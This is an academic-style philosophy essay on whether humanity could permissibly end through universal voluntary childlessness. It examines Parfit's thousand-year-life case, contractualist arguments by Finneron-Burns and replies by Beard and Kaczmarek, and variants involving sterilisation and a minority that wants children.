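# Whether humanity may end because people freely stop having children

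## The question and the ideas it needs

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. Most writing about it concerns catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, in which billions of people die early. Humanity could also end through non-replacement, which means having too few children for each generation to be as large as the one before it. Lasting, universal non-replacement would eventually reduce the population to zero, even if no one were killed.

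The branch of philosophy that asks what such an ending would mean morally is young. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls it existential ethics and says it started late because almost nobody in the West thought humanity could die out until the nineteenth century. People saw nature as a "Great Chain of Being" in which no link could be missing, and Christianity taught its own account of how the world would end. On Torres's account, philosophers began to work systematically through the alternatives only around 2015.

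Suppose that people everywhere stop having children. No government has forbidden it, and nobody has secretly made people infertile. Some people prefer their work or their friends, some dislike the idea of pregnancy, and nobody happens to choose otherwise. Machines grow the food, run the power stations and nurse the old. A hundred and ten years after the last birth, the last human being dies in her sleep, content with her life. Has anyone wronged anyone?

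One way to look for a victim is to go through individual rights. The right to life forbids killing, which rules out causing extinction by violence. The right to bodily integrity forbids doing things to people's bodies without their consent, such as sterilising them secretly or making a woman carry a pregnancy she does not want. Procreative autonomy is a person's right to decide whether or not to have children. A law against births would violate it even if the state only fined people and never touched their bodies, and so would a law requiring births. The right does not guarantee anyone a child. If no woman wants to have children with a man, he may be unhappy, but the women who turn him down have not violated his procreative autonomy.

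Nobody in the scene has violated any of these rights. Bodily integrity and procreative autonomy also make the ending harder to prevent, because a government that forced people to have children would violate both.

Whether that settles the matter depends on whether morality contains anything beyond what people can claim for themselves. On an individualist view, an act is wrong only because of what it does to particular people, such as violating their rights or claims. The best-known example is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject disallow it. Pummer (2024) takes a more recent, related view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, on which the reasons to do something depend wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against it from their own points of view. Jan Narveson expressed part of the appeal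 of such views when he remarked that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*).

### Bad outcomes, wrong acts and people with a complaint

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, begins with a case in which everyone agrees to have no children in exchange for living a thousand years. He asks whether the result would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly. The answers can differ, because "bad" describes how things turn out and "wrong" describes what someone does. An earthquake, for example, is bad even though nobody has acted wrongly. Parfit takes another example from the philosopher David Boonin, in which a rich person could save a distant child's life by giving a fairly small sum to an aid agency. Most people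 would say that it would be better if she gave the money, but that she does nothing wrong by keeping it.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) assumes that axiology has some bearing on what we ought to do and leaves open how much else does. Someone could therefore regard a world without people as a terrible loss and still hold that nobody in the scene above did anything wrong.

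Acting wrongly is also different from wronging someone, as two women imagined by Parfit illustrate. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die at forty instead of eighty. If she refuses the treatment, she wrongs that child, who could later complain of losing forty years of life. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Parfit thinks most of us believe that Clare ought to wait. But if she doesn't, the child she has can hardly complain, since its life is worth living and it would never have existed if she had waited. So if Clare acts wrongly, she seems to do so without wronging anyone.

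The No Complainants Claim is what Parfit calls the principle that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone it wrongs. A person can have a complaint in this sense without being made worse off by the act. Parfit counts acts that wrong people after they have died among the clearest examples.

Contractualism and the No Complainants Claim fit together easily. Parfit (1987) observed in *A Reply to Sterba* that, on a theory like Scanlon's, one may say that an act is wrong only if someone has a complaint that nobody can answer. Katz also describes some contractualists who hold that anyone who breaks a contractualist principle in dealing with another person thereby wrongs that person. Parfit notes that Scanlon does not take these claims to cover all of morality. A contractualist can therefore find no wrong in the scene and still think there is something to regret.

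### The process, the state, and who comes afterwards

Torres separates going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic killed everyone, but for different reasons. One objects to the suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short, but sees nothing bad about the world after the last death, since nobody can suffer from never having existed. The other also counts the future people who will never live. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that there could be 500 trillion of them if humanity lasted another ten million years. The second person may therefore consider the deaths of eight billion the smaller part of the disaster.

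A pandemic involves both sources of badness, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. In the imagined case of peaceful childlessness, nobody dies prematurely and nobody is miserable. Any remaining objection must therefore be to something else, most obviously the state of being extinct.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the contractualist philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would keep millions of people from being born, it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualism can admit only the last two, which are features of going extinct. The first two are features of being extinct, and on her view they cannot make an act wrong. If she is right, a contractualist has no objection to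 the scene, but only because the scene is stipulated to be free of such harms to existing people. A real population that was dying out might be lonely, frightened or badly cared for, and a contractualist would take all of that seriously.

Universally voluntary extinction is a special case in which everyone affected freely accepts the extinction, including people born while it is under way. The woman who dies last was a baby when births stopped, so she had no part in the decision that left her without younger company. The extinction is universally voluntary only if she came to accept it.

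"Extinction" is also ambiguous in another way. Writing in Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The extinction in the scene is final if the machines have no inner life, but if they have minds, they may be artificial successors, meaning artificial minds that carry on after humans and whose lives, for the sake of argument, matter morally. Philosophers disagree about what would make a machine's life matter. According to Mogensen, many tie moral standing to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, while others think that consciousness without such feelings, or even preferences without consciousness, might be enough.

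Some writers would not call it human extinction if we died out but left successors. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which a thinking machine could satisfy, and Toby Ord's remark that his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. She rejects this broad usage. In her view, humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if machines replace us, however well the machines do. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite outcomes.

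### Grounds for continuing

A reason for humanity to continue has a person-based ground if it rests on the rights, claims or interests of particular people, living, dead or future. The plainest example is old age, when frail people need younger people to feed them, treat them and keep the water running. If births stopped tomorrow in a world without capable machines, the last generation would have a very strong complaint. In the scene, machines do this work, so the last generation does not have that complaint.

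A collective ground rests on humanity as a whole, either on its value or on a right that it holds as a group. The leading example is Frick's (2017) view, in *On the survival of humanity*, that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to its final value. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains the idea with Frick's comparison to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, all of which we think worth preserving. Final value is easily confused with impersonal value, the goodness or badness of an outcome that does not consist in its being good or bad for anyone. A child's happiness has final value, but this value is not impersonal, because the happiness is good for the child. The value Frick finds in humanity is final and, on the most natural reading, also impersonal.

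Frick contrasts his answer with the view that humanity should survive because we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. On that view, what matters is the number of such lives and not humanity as such, so it is not a collective ground. It also does not rest on the claims of particular people, because the people who would live those lives may never exist. The view has opponents on both sides of the present divide. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns and Frick have both denied that extinction is wrong because it prevents many potential people from living.

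A person can care about humanity without wanting more people. Finneron-Burns compares this to valuing a forest. Someone who values a forest need not want more forests, but trees die, so she must want new trees in this one. Similarly, the value of humanity would give us a reason to have some children, but not as many as possible. A collective ground is also uncomfortable, as the comparison shows, because humanity might last longer if the people in it lived worse. Finneron-Burns is unsure whether humanity's value could ever outweigh their suffering. An individualist need not weigh the two, because she thinks humanity has no claims apart from those of its members.

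### How fast, and how many people it takes

Replacement takes about 2.1 births per woman. The figure is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. If women have *b* births each on average, every generation is the last one multiplied by *b*/2.1, and after *k* generations a world that began with 8 billion people contains

8 billion × (*b*/2.1)^*k*

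At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. If a generation lasts 30 years, the world's population falls to about 140 million after 300 years and below 1,000 after about 1,200 years. At 0.7 births per woman, each generation is one third the size of the one before, and the population falls below 1,000 after about 435 years. With no births at all, humanity ends when the last person now alive dies, in about 120 years.

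The calculation is crude because it treats everyone now alive as a single generation. Real generations overlap, and a young population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls. The threshold of 1,000 is also only a marker. Raising or lowering it tenfold moves the date by about 170 years in the 1.4 case.

Still, the speed of the decline affects whose consent is needed. If births stop at once, everyone who has to accept humanity's end is already alive. At 1.4 births per woman, about forty generations have to accept it in turn. Almost all of those generations are not yet born, and any of them could decide to have more children.

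Below-replacement fertility would end humanity only if it were very nearly universal and stayed that way. Suppose that 1% of the world's people, 80 million, keep having three children per woman while the other 99% have 1.4. The small group multiplies by 3/2.1, or about 1.43, in each generation. World population falls for roughly 185 years, to a low of about 1.4 billion, when the descendants of the 1% are already the majority. After about 390 years, those descendants alone number 8 billion.

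The result assumes that the children of large families have large families themselves. With three births per woman, up to three in ten of each generation can adopt the majority's habits without the group shrinking. If more than that do, the group shrinks too.

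## Everyone takes a thousand-year life and has no children

Parfit opens his last paper with a case in which births stop all at once. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method makes them unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. About a thousand years later, the last of them dies and human history ends. No one is secretly sterilised or left wanting children that others won't have.

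Unlike the people in the scene of contented childlessness, each person here gains about 920 years of life, assuming an ordinary lifespan of eighty. So each has an extremely strong reason to make a choice that ends humanity if everyone makes it.

Parfit sent the paper to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. The draft had no conclusion, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan prepared it for publication. Some of its gaps concern questions that this case raises.

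### Parfit's own answer

Some people would say that this ending is not bad and that nobody has acted wrongly. Parfit mentions pessimists, who think most lives contain too much suffering for anyone to be justified in starting them. He finds their view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thinks our successors could prevent most suffering. His main opponents are optimists, who think most lives are worth living, but also that no outcome is worse, and no act is wrong, unless it is worse for someone. Humanity's end is not worse for the people who would have come later, because they never exist, and everyone who does exist gets a longer life.

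Parfit rejects both principles because of the non-identity problem. Many choices affect which people come to exist. Someone who exists only because of a bad choice can't say that it made her worse off, so long as her life is worth living. This is true of Clare's child, who would never have existed if Clare had waited. If Clare's decision not to wait led to a worse outcome, as most people think, then an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

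Parfit's solution is to say that coming to exist and having a good life benefits a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. He calls this an existential benefit. One outcome can then be worse than another because it is less good for the people in it. Conceiving early is the worse outcome in Clare's case because the early child gets forty years of life, while the later child would have got eighty.

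On this view, the end of humanity would probably be far worse than its survival. The long lives would be good for the people who had them, but survival would be good for vastly more people. Parfit is considering the next million or billion years. If eight billion people took the treatment, they would live for a total of 8 trillion years. If the population instead stayed at eight billion for another million years, people would live for a total of 8,000 trillion years, in 100 trillion lives of eighty years each.

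Whether this outcome would be better or worse depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. If it had only a thousand years left, the two totals would be equal, and Parfit thinks it roughly true that the same total is better when fewer people share it. In his example, it is better for Tom to live to eighty than for Tom and Dick each to live to forty. The thousand-year lives would be the better outcome by that standard.

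Even with a long future, the comparison takes some judgement. Parfit's final principle counts both the total benefit and the benefit to each person, and he gives more weight to the latter. A thousand-year life is 12.5 times as long as an ordinary one, while the total number of years lived is a thousand times smaller. Parfit never applies the finished principle to this opening case. He says that a million people with superb lives would be better than a hundred billion whose lives are barely worth living, although the larger group has a hundred times the total benefit. But eighty good years are far better than a life barely worth living, so that example gives little support to the thousand-year choice. His verdict that this choice would be much worse seems reasonable, provided that the long future would be a good one.

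Parfit thinks the choice would be wrong, and compares it to ignoring risks to humanity's survival. The principle in his paper that comes closest to supporting this view is that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other possible act would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. This principle applies to Clare if she loses nothing by waiting two months, but not to people who can have children only by giving up 920 years of life.

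Parfit knew that the size of a sacrifice could matter. When he defends the principle, he says that he is not discussing how much morality can demand of us. Elsewhere in the paper he accepts that nobody has to risk their life to save a stranger, and he finds it fairly plausible that we should sometimes give smaller benefits to actual people instead of larger ones to merely possible people. If I need not risk death to save a stranger who already exists, it is hard to see why I must give up nine-tenths of my life so that a stranger can exist. The paper contains a good argument that the ending would be bad, but no good argument that the people who chose it acted wrongly.

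The answer could change if people could have two or three children first and take the treatment at forty. Letting humanity die out would then spare them only the ordinary burdens of having a family. Parfit's principle would come much closer to applying but still not quite fit, because pregnancy and bringing up a child always place some burden on somebody.

### The argument for permission

Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, her Oxford doctoral thesis, worked out a contractualist argument on which an ending like this would be permissible. She published a later version as *What’s wrong with human extinction?*. In outline, the argument is this:

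1. An act is not wrong if no one could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.
2. Only personal reasons can make a principle rejectable, that is, reasons to do with what the principle would mean for someone who lives under it.
3. A person who never comes into existence has no standpoint from which to object, and no interest in existing.
4. The loss of future lives and the loss of civilisation are therefore only impersonal reasons, and cannot make a principle rejectable.
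5. The other reasons against extinction are harms to people who exist at the time. If everyone freely accepts the extinction and it harms none of them, nobody has a reason of this kind.
6. So a universally voluntary extinction that harms no one is not wrong.

The second premise comes from Scanlon. Beard and Kaczmarek describe two restrictions he places on reasons for rejecting a principle: impersonal values are not themselves grounds for rejection, and only what individuals could say against the principle and its alternatives counts. A woman who prays in an old cathedral can object to a principle that lets anyone demolish it, because she would lose something. The building's value, considered apart from her and everyone else, gives nobody an objection.

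Beard and Kaczmarek quote two arguments for the third premise from Finneron-Burns's article. First, she argues that considering someone's standpoint means considering the burdens that person would bear under a principle. If a principle permits people not to create a child, and they don't create one, no child exists to bear a burden. Second, following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she argues that existence is not an interest but a precondition for having interests. On this view, not conceiving a child deprives no one of anything, unlike not feeding a child who already exists.

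This does not mean that people may treat the future as they like. In the thesis, Finneron-Burns argues that we owe future people the same justification that we owe the living. She distinguishes actual people, who will exist at some time, from possible people, whose existence depends on our choice. If humanity continues, people in the year 2300 can object to the waste we leave them. If it ends before then, there will be no one in 2300 whose objections we have ignored.

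### Four reasons against extinction

Finneron-Burns applies this test to the four reasons against extinction in her article, which the thesis sets out in more detail. One is that extinction would prevent billions of happy lives. She quotes a blog post by Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who say that the painful deaths of billions would be "by far, not the worst thing" about it. She says this objection might mean that we wrong the people we don't create, but possible people have no standpoint. It might instead mean that the world would contain less value, but then the reason is impersonal.

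Another reason is that we would lose the only intelligent life we know of, along with everything it has built. Finneron-Burns says she struggles to appreciate this thought. She agrees with the philosopher G. E. Moore, as she reads him, that such things matter only so far as they matter to human beings, and after extinction nobody would be left to miss them. A defender of civilisation might answer that this begs the question, since the dispute is about whether something can matter when nobody misses it. Even if she is wrong about the value of intelligent life and what it has built, her conclusion follows from the restriction on impersonal reasons. A contractualist could avoid it only by giving up that restriction or finding a living person who loses something.

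The reasons she accepts are physical pain or early death, and psychological trauma, including the despair of people whose projects lose their point. One affected standpoint is enough for a reasonable objection, so these reasons would still count even if most people were cheerful about the end. In Parfit's case nobody dies early, and if we assume that nobody despairs either, neither reason applies. If a government banned the treatment, however, billions of people could each object to losing 920 years. On this view, the choice is permissible, and stopping people from making it would be very hard to justify.

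Finneron-Burns accepts this, which is a little surprising. She begins her chapter on population size by calling it counterintuitive for a theory to permit extinction, and she counts it a virtue if a theory does not. Yet she ends by saying that contractualism can explain what is wrong with extinction in most cases but not all.

She makes the exception easier to accept by pointing out how narrow it is. Killing people, sterilising them by force and leaving them in despair all give somebody grounds to object, and she can hardly imagine a policy that avoids all three and that everyone would accept. She also allows that an extinction can be bad without being wrong.

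The narrowness is reassuring about the real world but a weaker defence of the theory. If it would be wrong for everyone to take the thousand-year life, then a theory that permits it is mistaken, even if nobody ever faces the choice. The distinction between bad and wrong helps her more, since many people who dislike the conclusion may be reacting only to how much would be lost.

### If each person may, may everyone?

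Nobody acts wrongly just by not having a child. It might not follow that everyone may remain childless, but Finneron-Burns seems to make this inference in her thesis. She says that no one has a duty to have children merely because those children would have good lives. "Analogously", she continues, human beings in general have no duty to create more human beings for that reason.

Even if each person may decline to do something, it doesn't necessarily follow that everyone may decline at once. Suppose everyone in a society is free to choose carpentry or law over medicine, and everyone does. Then a woman gets appendicitis and dies, though a surgeon could have treated her in an hour. She can't easily point to one carpenter and say that he owed her a medical degree. But she can object to a principle that lets everyone decline even when nobody else will do the work, because she dies as a result.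 So the carpenter may decline only as long as enough other people become doctors.

Contractualists can explain this because the principles they test are meant for everyone, so they have to consider what happens when everyone uses a permission. Finneron-Burns can therefore ask directly who could object to a principle that lets everyone remain childless, without having to infer anything from the fact that one childless person does nothing wrong.

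If she is right that possible people have no claims, then children who are never conceived have no claim to be conceived. This excuses a couple from having children however many other couples also decline, whereas the carpenter's excuse for not studying medicine depends on other people studying it.

People who are already alive are more like the woman with appendicitis. In Parfit's case, a person who took the treatment at ninety dies about ninety years before one who took it as a baby. So for most of the final century, everyone left is more than nine hundred years old, and their number keeps falling. If they become frail and have no machines to look after them, they need younger people just as the patient needed a surgeon. Those who chose the treatment as adults have only a weak complaint about the lack of younger people, since each of them also chose not to have children. Those who were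 small children at the time have a stronger one. Parfit specifies that everyone chooses the long life, but not how old they are when they choose or how healthy they are at the end.

The living might also have a complaint if they chose the treatment without accepting what would happen when everyone chose it. Suppose that each of eight billion people would like humanity to continue and assumes that others will have the children. They all take the treatment and learn the next morning that nobody is still fertile. Each choice was voluntary, but the extinction was not universally voluntary in the sense the argument needs, because people did not accept humanity's end. Some of them may now despair, which Finneron-Burns counts as a reason for complaint.

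People could have agreed to draw lots and refuse the treatment to one person in a thousand. That would leave eight million people able to have children, enough to keep humanity going if they had slightly more than two each, and nobody would force them to have any. But each loser in the lottery would lose 920 years of life so that others could feel less sad about the future. If we compare complaints one person at a time, as Scanlon's restriction suggests, the loser's complaint is probably the strongest, and she could reasonably reject the lottery.

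Asking for volunteers would have been much easier. It would have placed almost no burden on anyone, and only one person in a thousand would have needed to agree. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring people to ask before they all took an irreversible treatment. So if they all took it without asking, they might well have wronged one another, even though none of them was obliged to remain fertile. If they asked and nobody volunteered, this complaint would not apply.

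Parfit gives an example in which permissible acts add up to a disaster. Each generation might defensibly give some smaller benefits to people alive at the time instead of larger benefits to future people, but if every generation did so, together they could wreck the Earth. People would then have to live on the wrecked Earth, whereas no one would be left after the thousand-year lives ended, so the combined choices not to have children would have no victim.

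### Can an act be wrong if nobody can complain?

The choice might be wrong even if it has no victim. To rule that out, someone who thinks the choice is permissible needs the No Complainants Claim, that every wrong act wrongs someone. Parfit thinks this claim has considerable psychological force and some moral force. If nobody ever conceives a child, no child can receive less than others owe her.

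The No Complainants Claim also helps explain the Asymmetry, most people's belief that it is wrong to create a child whose life would be full of misery but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Only the miserable child would exist to complain about our choice. Anyone who gives up the claim needs another explanation of why it isn't wrong for couples to stop at two children or have none.

Parfit replies that avoiding complaints is only one of our moral aims. If we create people who have good lives, they have reason to be grateful to us. It may be more important not to give people reason for regret, but he thinks this is a difference of degree. We can avoid every complaint by doing nothing, but we have to act to do good. This gives us a reason to have children, but does not yet make it wrong to have none. I can also give a stranger reason to be grateful by paying for her holiday, and I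 don't wrong her if I keep my money.

He also has a more direct argument, which compares Clare with Sarah. Any child Sarah could have would die at forty, but would have a life well worth living. Most people think it isn't wrong for Sarah to have a child. Clare treats her child just as Sarah treats hers, so if Sarah doesn't wrong her child, it seems that Clare doesn't either. But most people think Clare acts wrongly. If they are right, an act can be wrong even if it wrongs no one.

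A contractualist might deny that the two children are in the same moral position. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Finneron-Burns argued in an earlier paper that we can wrong someone without harming her if we ignore the interests that belong to a standpoint. Clare's child might therefore object to a principle that lets parents ignore how long their child will live whenever waiting is a nuisance. Sarah can answer the same objection by saying that she couldn't have had a longer-lived child, but Clare can't say this. The argument works only if the child can object to a choice without which she would not exist, which many philosophers doubt.

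If it doesn't work, and Clare acts wrongly without wronging anyone, then the No Complainants Claim is false. But Clare's mistake was to create one person when, by giving up almost nothing, she could have created another who would have lived twice as long. The people who take the thousand-year life create nobody, and they would lose most of their lives if they chose the alternative. So someone can agree with Parfit about Clare and still think that these people do nothing wrong.

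### Claims to be brought into existence

Beard and Kaczmarek object to the step in the argument that excludes possible people. They think contractualists could allow possible people a claim to be brought into existence. In their view, Finneron-Burns considers people's interest in avoiding burdens but ignores their interest in receiving benefits. A person who never exists bears no burden, but she also does not receive the benefit of a good life. Using Parfit's idea of existential benefits, they say we can wrong her by not doing what would have been good for her, even though never existing is not worse for her.

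It is hard to say who has the claim. Beard and Kaczmarek look at the outcome we did not choose, in which the person exists, has a good life and is glad of it. They argue that her reasons in that outcome count against a principle that would lead to her never existing. They agree that a person who never exists can't give us reasons, but the reasons they have in mind come from the person who would have existed if we had acted differently.

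They support this with the case of creating someone who would suffer for fifty years. They expect Finneron-Burns to agree that doing so would wrong that person. If so, a harm can matter even though it comes from being brought into existence, and they see no reason why a benefit should be different. To the claim that existence is neutral, they reply that whether a life is in a person's interest depends on how good the life is, not on the bare fact of existing.

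Finneron-Burns's view offers a good answer to the comparison with wretched lives. She considers complaints made by people who exist in the outcome we actually bring about. A suffering person we create is there to complain, while a happy person we don't create is not. This rule is coherent and applies the same test to both cases. Beard and Kaczmarek want to consider the people in the outcome we rejected as well. Neither side can settle this by appealing to the word "interest", because they disagree about whose interests need an answer.

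Finneron-Burns also makes a more practical objection, which Beard and Kaczmarek find in a footnote to her article and in her earlier paper. If possible people had such claims, "even basic, everyday activities would be morally wrong". Who gets conceived depends on timing. A woman releases a different egg each month, so a short delay can lead to a different child, and even going for a walk can change who is born. Whatever we do, some possible person misses a good life because of it. If each of them can reject the principle we acted on, almost every principle can be rejected.

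Beard and Kaczmarek agree that this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that never existing is as bad for a person as having a life of no value. They think they can avoid it by allowing the claims of possible people to be weaker than those of actual people. They say it would be ad hoc to exclude possible people's claims only because they are hard to weigh.

Giving the claims less weight does not solve the problem by itself. If a year of life for a possible person counts for only a hundredth of a year for someone alive, an eighty-year life still counts for nearly ten months, which matters much more than a walk. A better reply is that the claims of possible people compete with one another. If my walk means that Anna is conceived and not Ben, Ben's claim is no stronger than the one Anna would have had if I had stayed at home. Their claims roughly cancel out, so they give me no strong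 reason to skip the walk.

That reply does not help when the choice is between a child and no child. The possible child's claim then has no rival and is weighed only against the burdens on the parents and others. If the claim had a hundredth of the ordinary weight, an eighty-year life would count for about ten months, which might not justify pregnancy and twenty years of work. At half the ordinary weight, it would count for forty years, and many couples would have a duty to have one child after another. Beard and Kaczmarek do not give a weight. Preserving ordinary procreative freedom would require either setting it low or giving great weight to people's freedom to decide about their own bodies and families.

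They concede that their argument could not force a contractualist to change her mind, and they regard the denial that possible people have claims as one legitimate position among several. The exchange later moved to another question. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend a duty to people who made sacrifices for later generations. Finneron-Burns (2024) returns to contractualism about the future in *What we owe to future people*, a book with the same title as the thesis. It has separate chapters on permissible procreation and optimal population size. She still works on extinction, and the University of Western Ontario's *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns* page lists among her current questions whether causing or allowing it would be bad or wrong.

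Even if possible people have claims, the people in Parfit's case do not necessarily act wrongly. Suppose that a woman can either take the treatment or have a child who will live to eighty. By having the child, she would lose 920 years and the child would gain eighty, so her claim is much stronger even if the child's counts in full. If the child could later take the treatment too, it would gain a thousand years, but her claim would be stronger if the child's counted for a tenth less. Beard and Kaczmarek's argument has more force where people would give up little by having children, as some might in the scene of contented childlessness.

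A critic could reply that the woman's 920 years should be weighed against the lives of everyone who would exist if humanity continued. *QB*, a forum post on how much future generations matter, makes the general point that even weak reasons can matter a great deal when enough value is at stake. If 100 trillion possible lives are at stake, giving them almost any weight above zero would be enough to outweigh the long lives of eight billion people. But this reply adds together the claims of different people, and Scanlon's restriction lets individuals object only on their own behalf. None of those 100 trillion people has an objection as strong as the woman's.

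## Some people are sterilised or want children when others do not

A contractualist can find nothing wrong with humanity ending through the thousand-year life, because everyone who takes it has agreed to it. Finneron-Burns also considers endings without such agreement. In one variant in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, somebody sterilises the whole population openly and painlessly. For example, a government might add a drug to the water that causes no discomfort, then announce what it has done.

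A woman of twenty-eight who was hoping for a baby has an obvious complaint, because she has lost the family she wanted. Her neighbour, who is the same age and has never wanted children, has lost nothing she was going to use, but it would be odd to tell her that the government has done nothing to her. The philosopher Rahul Kumar's work on wronging explains why she can complain too, since someone can take a decision about her body away from her without causing any harm that she feels. On his contractualist account, as *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* summarises it, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. The government owed the neighbour a justification for drugging her, and the fact that she wasn't going to have children doesn't provide one.

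Even if the government acted to spare future people from suffering, that is at most a reason against conceiving children whose lives would be wretched, and most children's lives aren't like that. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) think that parents corrupt themselves morally by having children, yet even they defend only voluntary extinction.

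### Sterilisation that nobody discovers

In another of Finneron-Burns's variants, the sterilisation is secret and never discovered. People who were still trying for babies would soon notice that something was wrong, even if they never learned who was responsible, and some of them would be miserable. The case is harder if nobody notices anything. Suppose a stranger secretly sterilises the contented people just after the last of them has decided against children. Since no one ever tries to conceive, every life goes exactly as it would have gone without the sterilisation, and humanity ends on the same day.

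In an example of John Locke's, someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a friend he longs to see. When the man wakes, he stays because he wants to, although he couldn't leave if he tried. The childless people are in a similar position. They remain childless by choice and do nothing wrong by it, but whoever sterilised them has wronged every one of them.

The people who were sterilised have a complaint even though they never notice a difference, because if a principle allowed undetectable sterilisation, nobody could rely on being able to change her mind. A woman who decides against children at thirty may feel differently at thirty-six. Nobody in the story does, but that is luck, and the stranger had no right to count on it.

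This wrong does not depend on humanity ending. If the stranger had sterilised one woman in Leeds while everyone else went on having children, he would have wronged her just as much. An individualist can say that eight billion such wrongs are worse than one, but not that the stranger commits a further wrong because nobody is left afterwards. Anyone who thinks he does must explain it by something other than individual rights.

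### Parents who agree for their children

Finneron-Burns also imagines parents who freely agree to an alteration that makes their children infertile. The children are too young to have a view, and when they grow up they find that their parents have already decided for them.

If a girl will die of leukaemia without a treatment that destroys her fertility, her parents should agree to it. Gheaus (2016), in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, reports the usual liberal view that we may control people who can't consent only in ways that advance their best interests. If a sterilising alteration also gave a daughter a thousand-year life, and only worked on babies, her parents might be able to defend it as a bargain she would probably welcome. But if it worked equally well at eighteen, they should have waited and let her choose.

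Gheaus considers the loss serious because she holds, following the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, that adults who would make adequate parents have a fundamental interest in bringing up a child. On this view, they have that interest because no other relationship offers the same intimacy with someone who depends on them so completely. Since the interest is in rearing a child rather than giving birth to one, a single infertile woman can satisfy it by adopting, but if a whole generation is infertile, there will be no children to adopt.

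Gheaus bases an argument about natural resources on this interest. If adults use up so much of the world's soil and water that their children can live comfortably but could not provide for children of their own, they wrong those children, who must either give up parenthood or bring up children without decent prospects. Leaving enough for one more generation only postpones the problem, because the grandchildren will want to be parents too, and so on. Gheaus concludes, without assuming that the unborn have any claims, that adults owe the children who are already alive a world that can sustain people indefinitely.

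Her reasoning about ruined soil applies easily to infertility. But it doesn't require anyone to keep humanity going, because adults owe children only the chance to become parents. If each generation gives the next that chance and the last one chooses not to use it, everyone has received what others owed them.

The daughter's complaint is less straightforward if the alteration happens before conception. When doctors alter a baby, that same baby would otherwise have been fertile. But if the procedure affects which egg and sperm meet, the daughter is in the position of Clare's child. Finneron-Burns argues in her thesis that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem. Gheaus avoids the problem by considering only children who already exist, so her argument doesn't cover what the parents do before conception. Once the daughter is born, Gheaus's argument would presumably give adults a duty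 to look for a cure.

Häyry and Sukenick would question whether the daughter has lost anything so important. In their view, having children gives our lives a purpose only because adults manipulate us into thinking so before we can form our own ideas. Perhaps that is true of some people. But parents who make their daughter infertile also decide for her before she can form her own ideas, and she can't later undo their decision.

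### A minority that wants children

Now suppose nobody interferes with anyone's body. 99% of people freely decide not to have children, while the other 1% want children and want humanity to continue. The minority might claim that nobody should stop them from having children. They might also claim that other people should have children.

An individualist readily grants the claim against interference. A law against births would deprive a woman in the minority of her chance to have a family, whereas without the law her neighbours would only have to put up with some noise and help pay for some schools. As Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon's restriction rules out adding complaints together, so the slight annoyance of 7.9 billion people can't be combined to outweigh one woman's loss.

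The same restriction counts against the claim that others should have children. If they don't, a woman in the minority may see her son grow up with few friends his own age and never find a partner, and her choir will eventually close. But to prevent this, another woman would have to go through a pregnancy she doesn't want and perhaps bring up the child, so her objection is stronger. The minority can't outweigh it by adding up the disappointments of eighty million people or by appealing to the value of humanity's survival. Adding up disappointments might not help them anyway, since the majority could add up its objections too.

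If only 1% of people wanted children, they could carry on alone and might in time repopulate the world. A much smaller minority might fail. If only six couples wanted children, their great-grandchildren would all be second cousins or closer, even if their descendants avoided marrying relatives for as long as possible. A few hundred people who wanted children might also fail if they were scattered over every continent and most of them never met.

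Would-be parents still can't demand that anyone bear a child for them, but they can ask for a lot of other help. People could put them in touch with one another and pay for their flights. Men in the majority could donate sperm at almost no inconvenience to themselves. Donating eggs involves injections and a minor operation, but some women might volunteer. If everyone refused even the least demanding help, a would-be parent could object that she was losing her chance of a family to spare others a trivial inconvenience.

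Gheaus thinks that people must preserve the resources others need to bring up children properly, though her argument does not depend on a right to assisted reproduction. In her example, Mary takes Ann on holiday to a place with only enough drinking water for the people who already live there. Ann must either go thirsty or take their water, and Mary has wronged her by forcing a choice on her that Mary could easily have prevented. If the majority closed the last maternity ward and the last school, would-be parents would face a similar choice between remaining childless and having children they couldn't look after properly. The majority would have little excuse for closing these services if machines could keep them running cheaply.

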